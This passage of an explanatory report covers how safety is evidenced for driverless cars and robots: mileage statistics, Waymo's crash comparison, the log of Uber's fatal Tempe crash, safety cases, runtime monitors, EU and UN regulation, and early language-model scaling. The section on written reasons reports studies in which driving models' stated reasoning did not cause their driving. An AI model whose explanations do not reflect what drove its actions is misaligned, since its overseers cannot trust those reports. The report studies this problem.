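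n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the figure to about 64 million miles. But a single death during the test would raise it, at 95% confidence, from 275 million to about 435 million. More ambitious goals take much longer, as Kalra and Paddock's figures show:

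| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a human-like rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

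A company can therefore learn a lot about crashes and injuries from driving, but it has to guess the death rate. That guess could be badly wrong if its cars avoid common minor crashes but handle some rare, deadly situation poorly.

The calculation also treats the car as a fixed product, while developers change the software frequently. The same fleet covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the company updates the software monthly and counts only the miles driven with each version, a month without a death rules out only death rates above about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. Earlier miles remain relevant when an update changes little. For example, a new parking routine probably doesn't affect motorway driving. But the company has to show which behaviour the update could have affected, and that is much harder after it has retrained one large network that does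 all the driving.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that allowing driverless cars on the road before their safety is certain might help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, although the crashes they caused in the meantime could turn the public against the whole industry.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project, whose test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, too few to compare injuries with those caused by human drivers. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison based on 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They counted Waymo's crashes at several levels of severity. They then used police records from the same cities to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, adjusting for the areas where Waymo's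 cars drove most.

They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. Suppose, in round numbers, that human drivers would have had 13 of them over the same distance and Waymo had two. If Waymo's true average were seven, it would still have two or fewer about 3% of the time by chance. Waymo later extended the comparison on its website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and put the reduction at 91%.

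The human crash rate is the less certain side of the comparison. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. Correcting for this raises the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. A company that reports all its own crashes looks worse than it should without this correction, but the correction makes its advantage depend on a rough estimate. The average human driver is also a low standard, because the figures include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo's own employees did the analysis, although outsiders can check much of it against public crash reports.

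Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that Waymo's record cannot yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The 127 million miles were less than half of RAND's minimum, which applies only if nobody dies. It can also be hard to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. A strict count would include this crash, even though it is not evidence of how well Waymo's software drives.

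Waymo's data are good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they operate, and collecting the data did not require anyone to understand the software. The data are less useful for predicting how the cars will behave in a new city or after a major update.

### What the log of a fatal crash revealed

A crash can supply evidence if the car recorded what its software was doing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

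Uber's software was modular, which means that engineers had divided the job of driving into stages. The perception stage used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to find objects and classify each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction stage estimated where each object would go, and the planning stage chose the car's path and speed. Each stage passed its results on in a form that people could read, and the car stored them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, used them to reconstruct the last seconds. The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes these steps:

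| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Software's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
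| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and waits |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away. The car's log showed that the software tracked her until the crash but kept misclassifying her and mispredicting her path. An investigator with only the car's video, where she becomes visible about two seconds before impact, might have concluded that the car failed to detect her in the dark.

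Much of the timeline follows from rules that Uber's engineers had chosen. Whenever the perception system changed an object's class, the prediction system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly disregarded Herzberg's steady movement across the road. It then relied on default predictions for the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only by observing the pedestrian's movement, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

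Once the software recognised an emergency, another rule delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then nothing could, so it planned a gentle slowdown.

An earlier correct prediction would have given the car enough room to stop. Uber let the software brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with deceleration increasing by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and started controlled braking more than four seconds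 before impact.

A reviewer could have read all of these rules before the crash, since none was hidden inside a neural network, and asked what would happen to somebody crossing in the middle of the block. The hard part was noticing what the rules left out, as with the expert system that diagnosed a man with a woman's disease. Road testing had not exposed the gap either, although Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

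The log doesn't show why the perception system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, and finding out might have required studying the classifier. But the investigators could identify serious faults without that answer, and Uber could fix them. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

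The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. According to Fortune, the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

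### Why developers moved to end-to-end models

Several developers have since moved from the kind of design that made this timeline possible to end-to-end models, in which a single trained network turns camera images and other sensor data into a path for the car or into steering and braking commands. The network's intermediate steps are long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. After a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators would have the sensor recordings and the commands. They could edit the recordings, for instance by removing the bicycle, and rerun the network to see whether it braked, but there would be no classification of Herzberg to look up.

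Developers accept this because dividing the job into stages loses information. A planner that receives only "pedestrian, two metres from the kerb, standing still" cannot take into account that the person is looking at a phone. Engineers can add a field for that only if they think of it first. In an end-to-end model, training adjusts every part of the network to improve the driving, so the network can pass on whatever information turns out to help.

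End-to-end models can also be cheaper to introduce in new places. Uber's system worked only on routes that staff had already driven manually to build detailed maps. In October 2026 Japan proposed that UN regulators examine end-to-end systems. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan listed benefits including less dependence on such maps and more flexible responses to traffic. It also said it was difficult to see how the model reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour and find the root cause of an accident.

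In 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a network trained on millions of video clips. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, argued in 2025 that nobody can write down all the preferences involved in driving, that the boundaries between separate software stages are poorly defined, and that a single network responds in a predictable time. The British company Wayve also builds end-to-end systems, which it wants to drive in unfamiliar cities without detailed maps. These arguments concern performance, latency and cost. The evidence for them is harder to judge than Waymo's. Most of the mileage behind Tesla's published safety figures comes from cars supervised by a human driver, so the figures measure the software and the driver together.

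An end-to-end network can still produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD, from the automotive benchmark, does this, and Tesla has shown its own network producing three-dimensional maps of the space around the car. A log of such outputs would look much like the Tempe log but might be less useful. Uber's planner had little information beyond each object's class, position and predicted path, so the log recorded what its decisions were based on. A network that produces a map alongside its steering commands may base the steering on something that isn't in the map, which makes the map a kind of post hoc explanation.

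Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving systems to carmakers, combines learned perception with explicit safety rules. It published them in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the minimum distance d to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the following car's speed, u is the front car's speed and ρ is the time the following car takes to respond. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the following car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes only at b, while the front car brakes at its maximum, B. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the following car takes half a second to respond, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 40 metres.

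Anyone can check this rule, and a log can show whether a car followed it. But the rule works only if the car's perception and prediction are correct. For most of the time leading up to the Tempe crash, the software placed Herzberg outside the car's lane and predicted that she would stay out of it. Even a perfect rule for keeping a distance from things in the lane would not have made the car brake during that time.

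### Do written reasons cause the driving?

Some newer models write out reasons for what they do. Alpamayo-R1, which Nvidia presented in October 2025, writes a short text about the situation, for example that it should slow down for a cyclist ahead, and then plans a path. Nvidia reported that the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths, and responded in 99 milliseconds. Further training made the text and the path agree more often, improving Nvidia's measure of consistency by 37%.

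Agreement between the text and the car's path is useful, since an investigator would learn little if the car output "stopping" and drove on. But it doesn't show that the text caused the path. The network could compute a path from the images and then generate a sentence to match, as in Lipton's game-playing example. Engineers can test this better by changing the text while keeping the images the same. If they replace "a cyclist is ahead, slow down" with "the road is clear" and the car still slows down, it was not relying on the sentence.

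In 2025, Xurui Song and colleagues ran a related experiment on driving models they had trained to write out their reasoning before choosing how to drive. The models drove much worse without data about the car's own motion and route, but removing the reasoning made little difference. The researchers concluded that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training. Because they tested their own models, the result may not hold for Nvidia's, but Nvidia has released its model, so outsiders can run the same kind of test on it. In 2024, Wayve built a model that drives and comments on its driving, and acknowledged that it still had to measure how well the comments matched the decisions.

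Investigators should treat a driving system's written reasons as a lead to check, as Lapuschkin's team did with its heat maps, until the developer shows that changing those reasons changes the driving in the expected way.

### The argument that a car is safe enough

Since neither miles nor explanations can establish whether a car is safe, evaluators increasingly ask for a safety case, which divides the claim that the car is safe into smaller claims and links each to evidence. One claim might be that the car avoids people who cross away from crosswalks at night. The evidence could include track tests with dummies, thousands of simulated crossings and records of near misses. The safety case must also include an argument that this evidence covers the situations the car will meet. An assessor can then look for gaps, for example by asking whether the simulations include a person whom the software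 keeps reclassifying.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and requires the developer to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark.

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Older safety standards for cars mainly concern malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software crash. The car in Tempe reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It followed its programming in a situation its designers had not planned for. Under ISO 21448, developers look for such situations, reduce the risk from those they find, and collect evidence that few dangerous ones remain undiscovered. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for parts that use AI, including how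 to choose training data and how to monitor a model after release. A developer following it might check whether the training data include people pushing bicycles in the dark.

None of the three documents requires an interpretable network. An interpretable component can make a safety argument easier to support, because engineers can show why it will behave the same way in untested situations. A developer with a black box has to rely more on testing and on safeguards around the network.

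A company writes its own safety case, so the case's value depends on assessors who know enough to challenge it. According to a UN proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies had developed the AI.

### What regulators require in late 2026

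On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Countries voted on the same requirements under two older agreements. CTV News explains that members of the 1958 agreement will accept vehicles approved in one another's countries, while the 1998 agreement, which includes the US, China and Canada, has no mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote.)

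The rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and other tests are credible, and monitor its cars after they go on sale. Each car must record safety-relevant data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes the safety case as the draft's "center of gravity". The draft set broad requirements, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it set no numerical thresholds and did not require any particular technology. A manufacturer can therefore use an end-to-end black box if it can argue convincingly that the car is safe.

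Monitoring after release also helps when there are too few deaths to count, because near misses are far more common. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on measures that could serve as early warnings. On a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. Regulators could use such measures to notice that an update has made a fleet riskier before anyone dies. But this works only for dangers that produce near misses first, and a car that does not recognise a pedestrian may not record a near miss.

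The required recorder does not guarantee a log like the one from Tempe. According to Sidley, the draft required data to be retrievable in a standard format, with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret them. A modular system can store its classifications and predictions in such a format, but an end-to-end model may have only its inputs and outputs to store. UN regulators set up a working group on event data recorders for automated vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the group's first meeting for 30 November 2026.

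The US voted for the UN rules but doesn't have to adopt them, and Sidley thought it almost certainly would not. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026 no federal regulation covered automated driving as a whole. Vehicles must still meet general federal safety standards. *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes research by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on how 81 of these standards apply to designs such as driverless cars. In July 2026 NHTSA began consulting on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. Comments are open until July 2027.

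The US requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance to NHTSA. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew this requirement for three years in a shorter form focused on safety-critical information. Outsiders can check Waymo's figures partly because of these reports. Dropping minor crashes from them would save companies work but remove some of the data that makes RAND's smaller mileage targets achievable.

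Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, makes a named company responsible for how each one drives, and creates inspectors to investigate incidents. It doesn't require an interpretable network either. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services beforehand. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

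The UN rules are the most likely to change. Japan has proposed that regulators identify the problems that end-to-end systems raise, discuss whether those systems need their own requirements, and then amend the text. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through checks on how a company manages data, testing and changes to its models, which would avoid special tests for AI and new approval for each model update. This would suit companies that update their software often, but it would do little to help an investigator find out why a car failed to brake. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts of the next amendments.

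## Robotics, where certified safety functions surround learned controllers

Self-driving cars have to share the road with everyone else, but factory engineers could keep people away from their machines. For decades, they made industrial robots safe mainly by putting fences around them, because a robot arm that repeats a programmed movement will hit anyone who stands in its path.

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), describes two main kinds of fence. A fixed guard opens only with tools. An interlocking guard is a gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it and prevents a restart until somebody closes it. If a person could reach the arm before it stops, the gate must also stay locked until the arm has stopped.

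### Putting a number on a safety function

Stopping the robot when the gate opens is a safety function, meaning that its failure could put people at more risk. Engineers decide how reliable each safety function has to be. The standard ISO 13849 grades these functions from performance level a to e, according to how often they fail dangerously, for example by leaving the robot running when the gate opens.

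ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, assigns default levels to particular functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the robot standards committee, gives several examples from the 2025 edition.

| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Where ISO 10218 uses it |
|---|---|---|
| b | 3 to 10 | Most controls on robots too weak to do much harm |
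| c | 1 to 3 | Emergency stop |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | Stop triggered by a gate or sensor; speed limit of at most 250 millimetres per second |

The emergency stop has a lower level than the automatic stop. It works only if somebody presses the button in time, and EU law treats it as a backup to other safeguards.

A manufacturer can't establish level d by testing alone. One robot would have to run day and night for some 340 years, or about 3 million hours, without a dangerous failure to show a rate below one per million hours with 95% confidence. This is the method RAND used for cars.

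Engineers calculate the rate from the parts instead. Suppose either of two separate circuits can stop the robot, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, which is ten times too often for level d. If a self-test finds a failed circuit within eight hours, both will fail by coincidence less than once in a billion hours. A single cause that disables both, such as a power surge, is more likely. If 2% of failures have a shared cause, the pair fails dangerously about once in five million hours, which is good enough for level d.

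This method works because engineers know how often electronic parts fail. It doesn't work for a trained network, whose mistakes come from particular inputs rather than wear, so a second copy would make the same mistakes at the same time.

Fences also take up space and prevent people and robots from working together. Collaborative robots, or cobots, can often do without them. Some slow down or stop as a person approaches. Others may touch people, but only within limits on force and pressure. The force limits mostly apply to broad contact with the robot's arm, and the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges. The standard also distinguishes between clamping a person's hand against a table and pushing their arm aside, because a clamped hand can't move away.

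### One cycle of a runtime monitor

These requirements favour a design in which a learned controller proposes each movement and a separate, much simpler program, called a runtime monitor, checks it. The monitor can allow the movement, limit it or stop the robot. Google DeepMind described a similar arrangement in 2025 for its Gemini Robotics models, which developers can connect to safety-critical controllers for each type of robot.

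A monitor that keeps a robot away from people needs a rule for the minimum distance d:

d = h(r + v/a) + vr + v²/2a + c

The first term is how far a person walking at speed h gets before the robot stops. The robot takes r seconds to react and then brakes from speed v at a rate a, and the next two terms are the distance it covers in the process. The last term, c, is a margin for measurement errors. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the margin is 0.2 metres. One control cycle might go as follows:

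1. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person as 0.9 metres.
2. The learned controller proposes moving the arm towards the person at 1 metre per second.
3. The monitor calculates that this speed requires a distance of 0.985 metres, so it rejects the proposal.
4. It checks the next speed on its list, 0.8 metres per second, which requires 0.84 metres. The robot moves at that speed.
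5. The monitor records the measured distance, the proposed speed and the speed it allowed.

If the cycle repeats every 10 milliseconds and the person keeps walking towards the robot, the gap shrinks by 24 millimetres each cycle. After three more cycles the gap is 0.828 metres, and the monitor slows the robot again. At 0.36 metres or less, the monitor doesn't allow the robot to move towards the person.

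An auditor can check this monitor without knowing anything about the learned controller. The arithmetic is short enough to check by hand. A test program can feed the monitor millions of distances and proposed speeds, including absurd ones, and confirm that it never allows a speed above the limit. Engineers can measure the braking on the real arm. The developer can retrain the controller without repeating these tests, as long as the monitor, the brakes and the load stay the same.

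### Mistakes that pass the monitor

The monitor's reliability depends on its measurements. A scanner at ankle height will detect a person's legs but not an arm reaching across a table. If the developer replaces the scanner with a camera and a network trained to recognise people, the monitor's formula is as easy to read as before, but it depends on the output of a black box. Mobileye's distance rule for cars has the same weakness.

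The monitor also checks only distance and speed. A kitchen robot could pour bleach into a cup without breaking the rule, or put a heavy pan on the edge of a shelf, where it falls on somebody an hour later. Limiting force doesn't solve this, because a push that is harmless from a padded arm can cause a serious wound if the gripper is holding a knife. A contact monitor therefore has to account for what the robot is carrying. Engineers can add rules for such dangers, but only for the ones they anticipate.

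### Ranked by success and speed

Many researchers who train robots now work on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and output movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person controlling them. The output may be just seven numbers, six for how to move and turn the gripper and one for whether to open or close it.

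In February 2025, Moo Jin Kim and two colleagues at Stanford University published a better way to adapt one of these models, OpenVLA, to new tasks, in a paper subtitled "Optimizing Speed and Success". They tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, with 500 attempts at each group. An attempt counts as a success if the objects end up where they should. The average success rate rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the model generated actions 26 times as fast, largely because it produced several at once. On a real two-armed robot, the new method's success rate was up to 15 percentage points higher than those of other leading methods.

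This is a big improvement, but the score doesn't show how safe the robot is, because an attempt can count as a success even if the arm knocks something on the way. The success rate is also far below the reliability engineers expect of a safety function. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, a robot that succeeds 97.1% of the time fails about once every 17 minutes. Most of those failures would be harmless, such as a dropped cup. But to meet level d without a monitor, the robot could fail dangerously in at most one attempt in 120 million.

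The score may not even show that the model follows instructions. In October 2025, Senyu Fei and colleagues altered LIBERO in seven ways, including the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Some modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Changing the wording made little difference, and further tests suggested that the models were largely ignoring the instructions. They could still score well because the standard test scenes closely resemble the training data, which is also why testing missed the horse classifier's reliance on the photographer's tag.

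Some researchers do train for safety. Borong Zhang and colleagues at Peking University penalised a model in simulation for unsafe behaviour such as collisions. In 2025 they reported about 84% less unsafe behaviour, by their measure, than with the leading alternative, and a slightly higher success rate. Fewer collisions would make a monitor's job easier, but the monitor would still be needed because the result is an average over simulated tasks.

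### What the standards ask for

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is much more specific about safety functions than the 2011 edition. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the old edition required only a few, while the new one requires more than 20. The old edition required performance level d for safety-related controls in general, whereas the new one sets a default level for each function. A designer who wants to use a different level must carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

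ISO and IEC published guidance on AI in safety functions in 2024, as the technical report TR 5469. The report sorts uses of AI on a range from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that is separated well enough that it can't affect one. It also sorts the technology into three classes by how well existing safety methods can deal with it. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs extra evidence, and nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough for the third. The report discusses designs such as a conventional monitor that keeps an AI system within safe limits. It is only guidance, so a manufacturer can't claim certification to it.

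### The EU's rules on self-evolving behaviour

On 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will replace a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess any safety function that relies on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The EU's reasons are these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. The regulation addresses opacity by requiring an outside assessor and doesn't require the model to be interpretable.

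This rule gives manufacturers a commercial reason to use a conventional monitor. A manufacturer can probably avoid the independent assessment if a learned controller only proposes movements and the monitor performs the safety function, but may need one if a trained network detects people and triggers the stop.

Most developers stop training a network before they sell it, and it is unclear whether such a network is "self-evolving" under the Regulation. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it is, because its behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. CEN's *Q&A report machinery webinar* (2024) records a participant's opposite view, that the term refers to learning during operation. The Regulation's explanation doesn't settle the matter. It excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A finished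 network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense.

The first reading better fits the Regulation's concern with opacity, because a network is just as opaque after training ends. But manufacturers need an official answer, and the European Commission's expert group was still working on its guide to the Regulation in April 2026, according to *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). Four industry associations had asked for the AI rules to start at least 24 months after the official interpretation was ready. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that trade unions objected and that the associations dropped this request by March 2026, without saying why.

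The Regulation also sets requirements for the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- It must record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.

A separate rule requires a five-year log of which versions of the safety software the machine has received. Together, these records would help an investigator find out whether an accident followed an update. But the Regulation requires them only so that a national authority can check whether the machine complies with the law, and it doesn't give an injured worker a right to see them. The decision record covers only the safety systems, so in the bleach example it might show that the robot kept its distance perfectly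 but not why it picked up the bottle.

One provision comes closer to requiring an explanation. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do "and why", in a form they can understand. A manufacturer could probably comply with a post hoc explanation, such as the on-screen message "moving left to collect box", whether or not it reflects the network's computation.

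Until July 2026, the EU planned to apply the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems to machinery as well. Under the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby group, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that ending the double assessment will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. KAN, a German workplace-safety body, describes the change as late and contentious in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

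Machinery will therefore have its own rules on learned safety functions from January 2027, but the equivalent of the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, instructions and human oversight may not apply until August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and that the Regulation has no official standards for AI yet. Even the new ISO 10218 has official status only under the old directive. It received that status in September 2026, four months before the Regulation replaces the directive.

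### Humanoids can't just switch off

All these safeguards depend on a robot being safe once it stops. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its balance, so if an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the stop was supposed to protect. A study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still.

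Keeping a distance is also a problem for humanoid robots. In a 2025 talk reported in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that mobile warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, but humanoids are meant to touch things. She said no humanoid could safely share a space with people, even without handling the same objects.

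The Machinery Regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could crouch before it switches off. Its balance controller would then have to work during the emergency, which arguably makes it part of the safety function. If developers trained that controller with machine learning, they would lose much of the benefit of separating learned components from certified ones.

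ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance themselves. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025 and should take three years. ISO had a committee draft by mid-2026. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in someone's home.

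Companies are already developing humanoid robots to work close to people, but research on standards is limited. Agility unveiled one such robot in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with much less work on standards or cybersecurity.

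China, whose companies have developed more than 400 humanoid models, is planning its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan that runs through 2028. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on nine proposed mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. The ninth, on ethics, would require every humanoid to have a unique code that nobody can alter, to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and to ask before intimate physical contact, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026). It would also cover how to trace responsibility. These are plans to write standards, so the detailed requirements don't exist yet.

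### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

In 2017 the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry a recorder like the ones in aircraft. They called it an ethical black box, a confusing name because its purpose is to make the robot's behaviour easier to investigate. It would continuously store what the robot sensed, did and decided, and where possible the reasons for its decisions. With a learned controller, the recorder can store the camera images and the movement that followed, but the network may not produce any reasons to store.

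Winfield also led work on IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It treats transparency as something different for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it defines levels from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The levels for users are roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
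|---|---|
| 1 | Written information with examples of how the system behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training, such as a simulation |
| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what the system just did |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user's needs |

A black box with a good manual and a simulator could reach level 2. From level 3 upwards, a robot with a learned controller would usually have to rely on post hoc explanations. Buyers can specify the levels they want, because the standard doesn't set one level for every robot. An assessor can then check a product against those levels. A care home might ask for level 3 for its residents and a higher level for investigators. The levels for investigators mainly concern what the robot records.

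There is little evidence that manufacturers have adopted either the recorder or IEEE 7001. Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a draft specification of the recorder for social robots in 2022 and have tested it in staged accidents. Most published uses of IEEE 7001 are academic case studies. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require the machines it covers to keep a decision record, though a much narrower one than the proposed recorder would keep.

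## Language models since 2018, from capability scores to demands for safety evidence

A monitor can check a robot's behavior with a short formula based on a few numbers, such as distance and speed, but nobody has a formula that short for checking the text and code a language model produces.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training sets). The largest models since then have had hundreds of billions or more. Many now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using the internet. For most of that time, developers chose among designs by test scores, speed and price. Some also publish evidence about whether their models are safe to release. In 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue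 training their most advanced models.

### A score that improves on schedule

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computation. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version:

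L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens should have a loss of about 2.18, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the right token. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, which takes about a hundred times the computation, the loss should fall to 1.94 and the probability should rise to 14%. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the constants, but the general shape of the curve held up.

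A company can therefore train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate how well a much more expensive model will perform before paying for it. Interpretability has no agreed score to plot, so nobody can forecast it this way.

The curve predicts loss but not which tasks a model will be able to do, and it describes only one way of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling curves would suggest a slowdown.

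### What makes an answer cheap

Training is a large expense before release, and the company then pays for computation with every answer. To produce one token, the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so hardware that reads 3,500 gigabytes a second needs 40 milliseconds per token.

Developers have several ways to reduce this:

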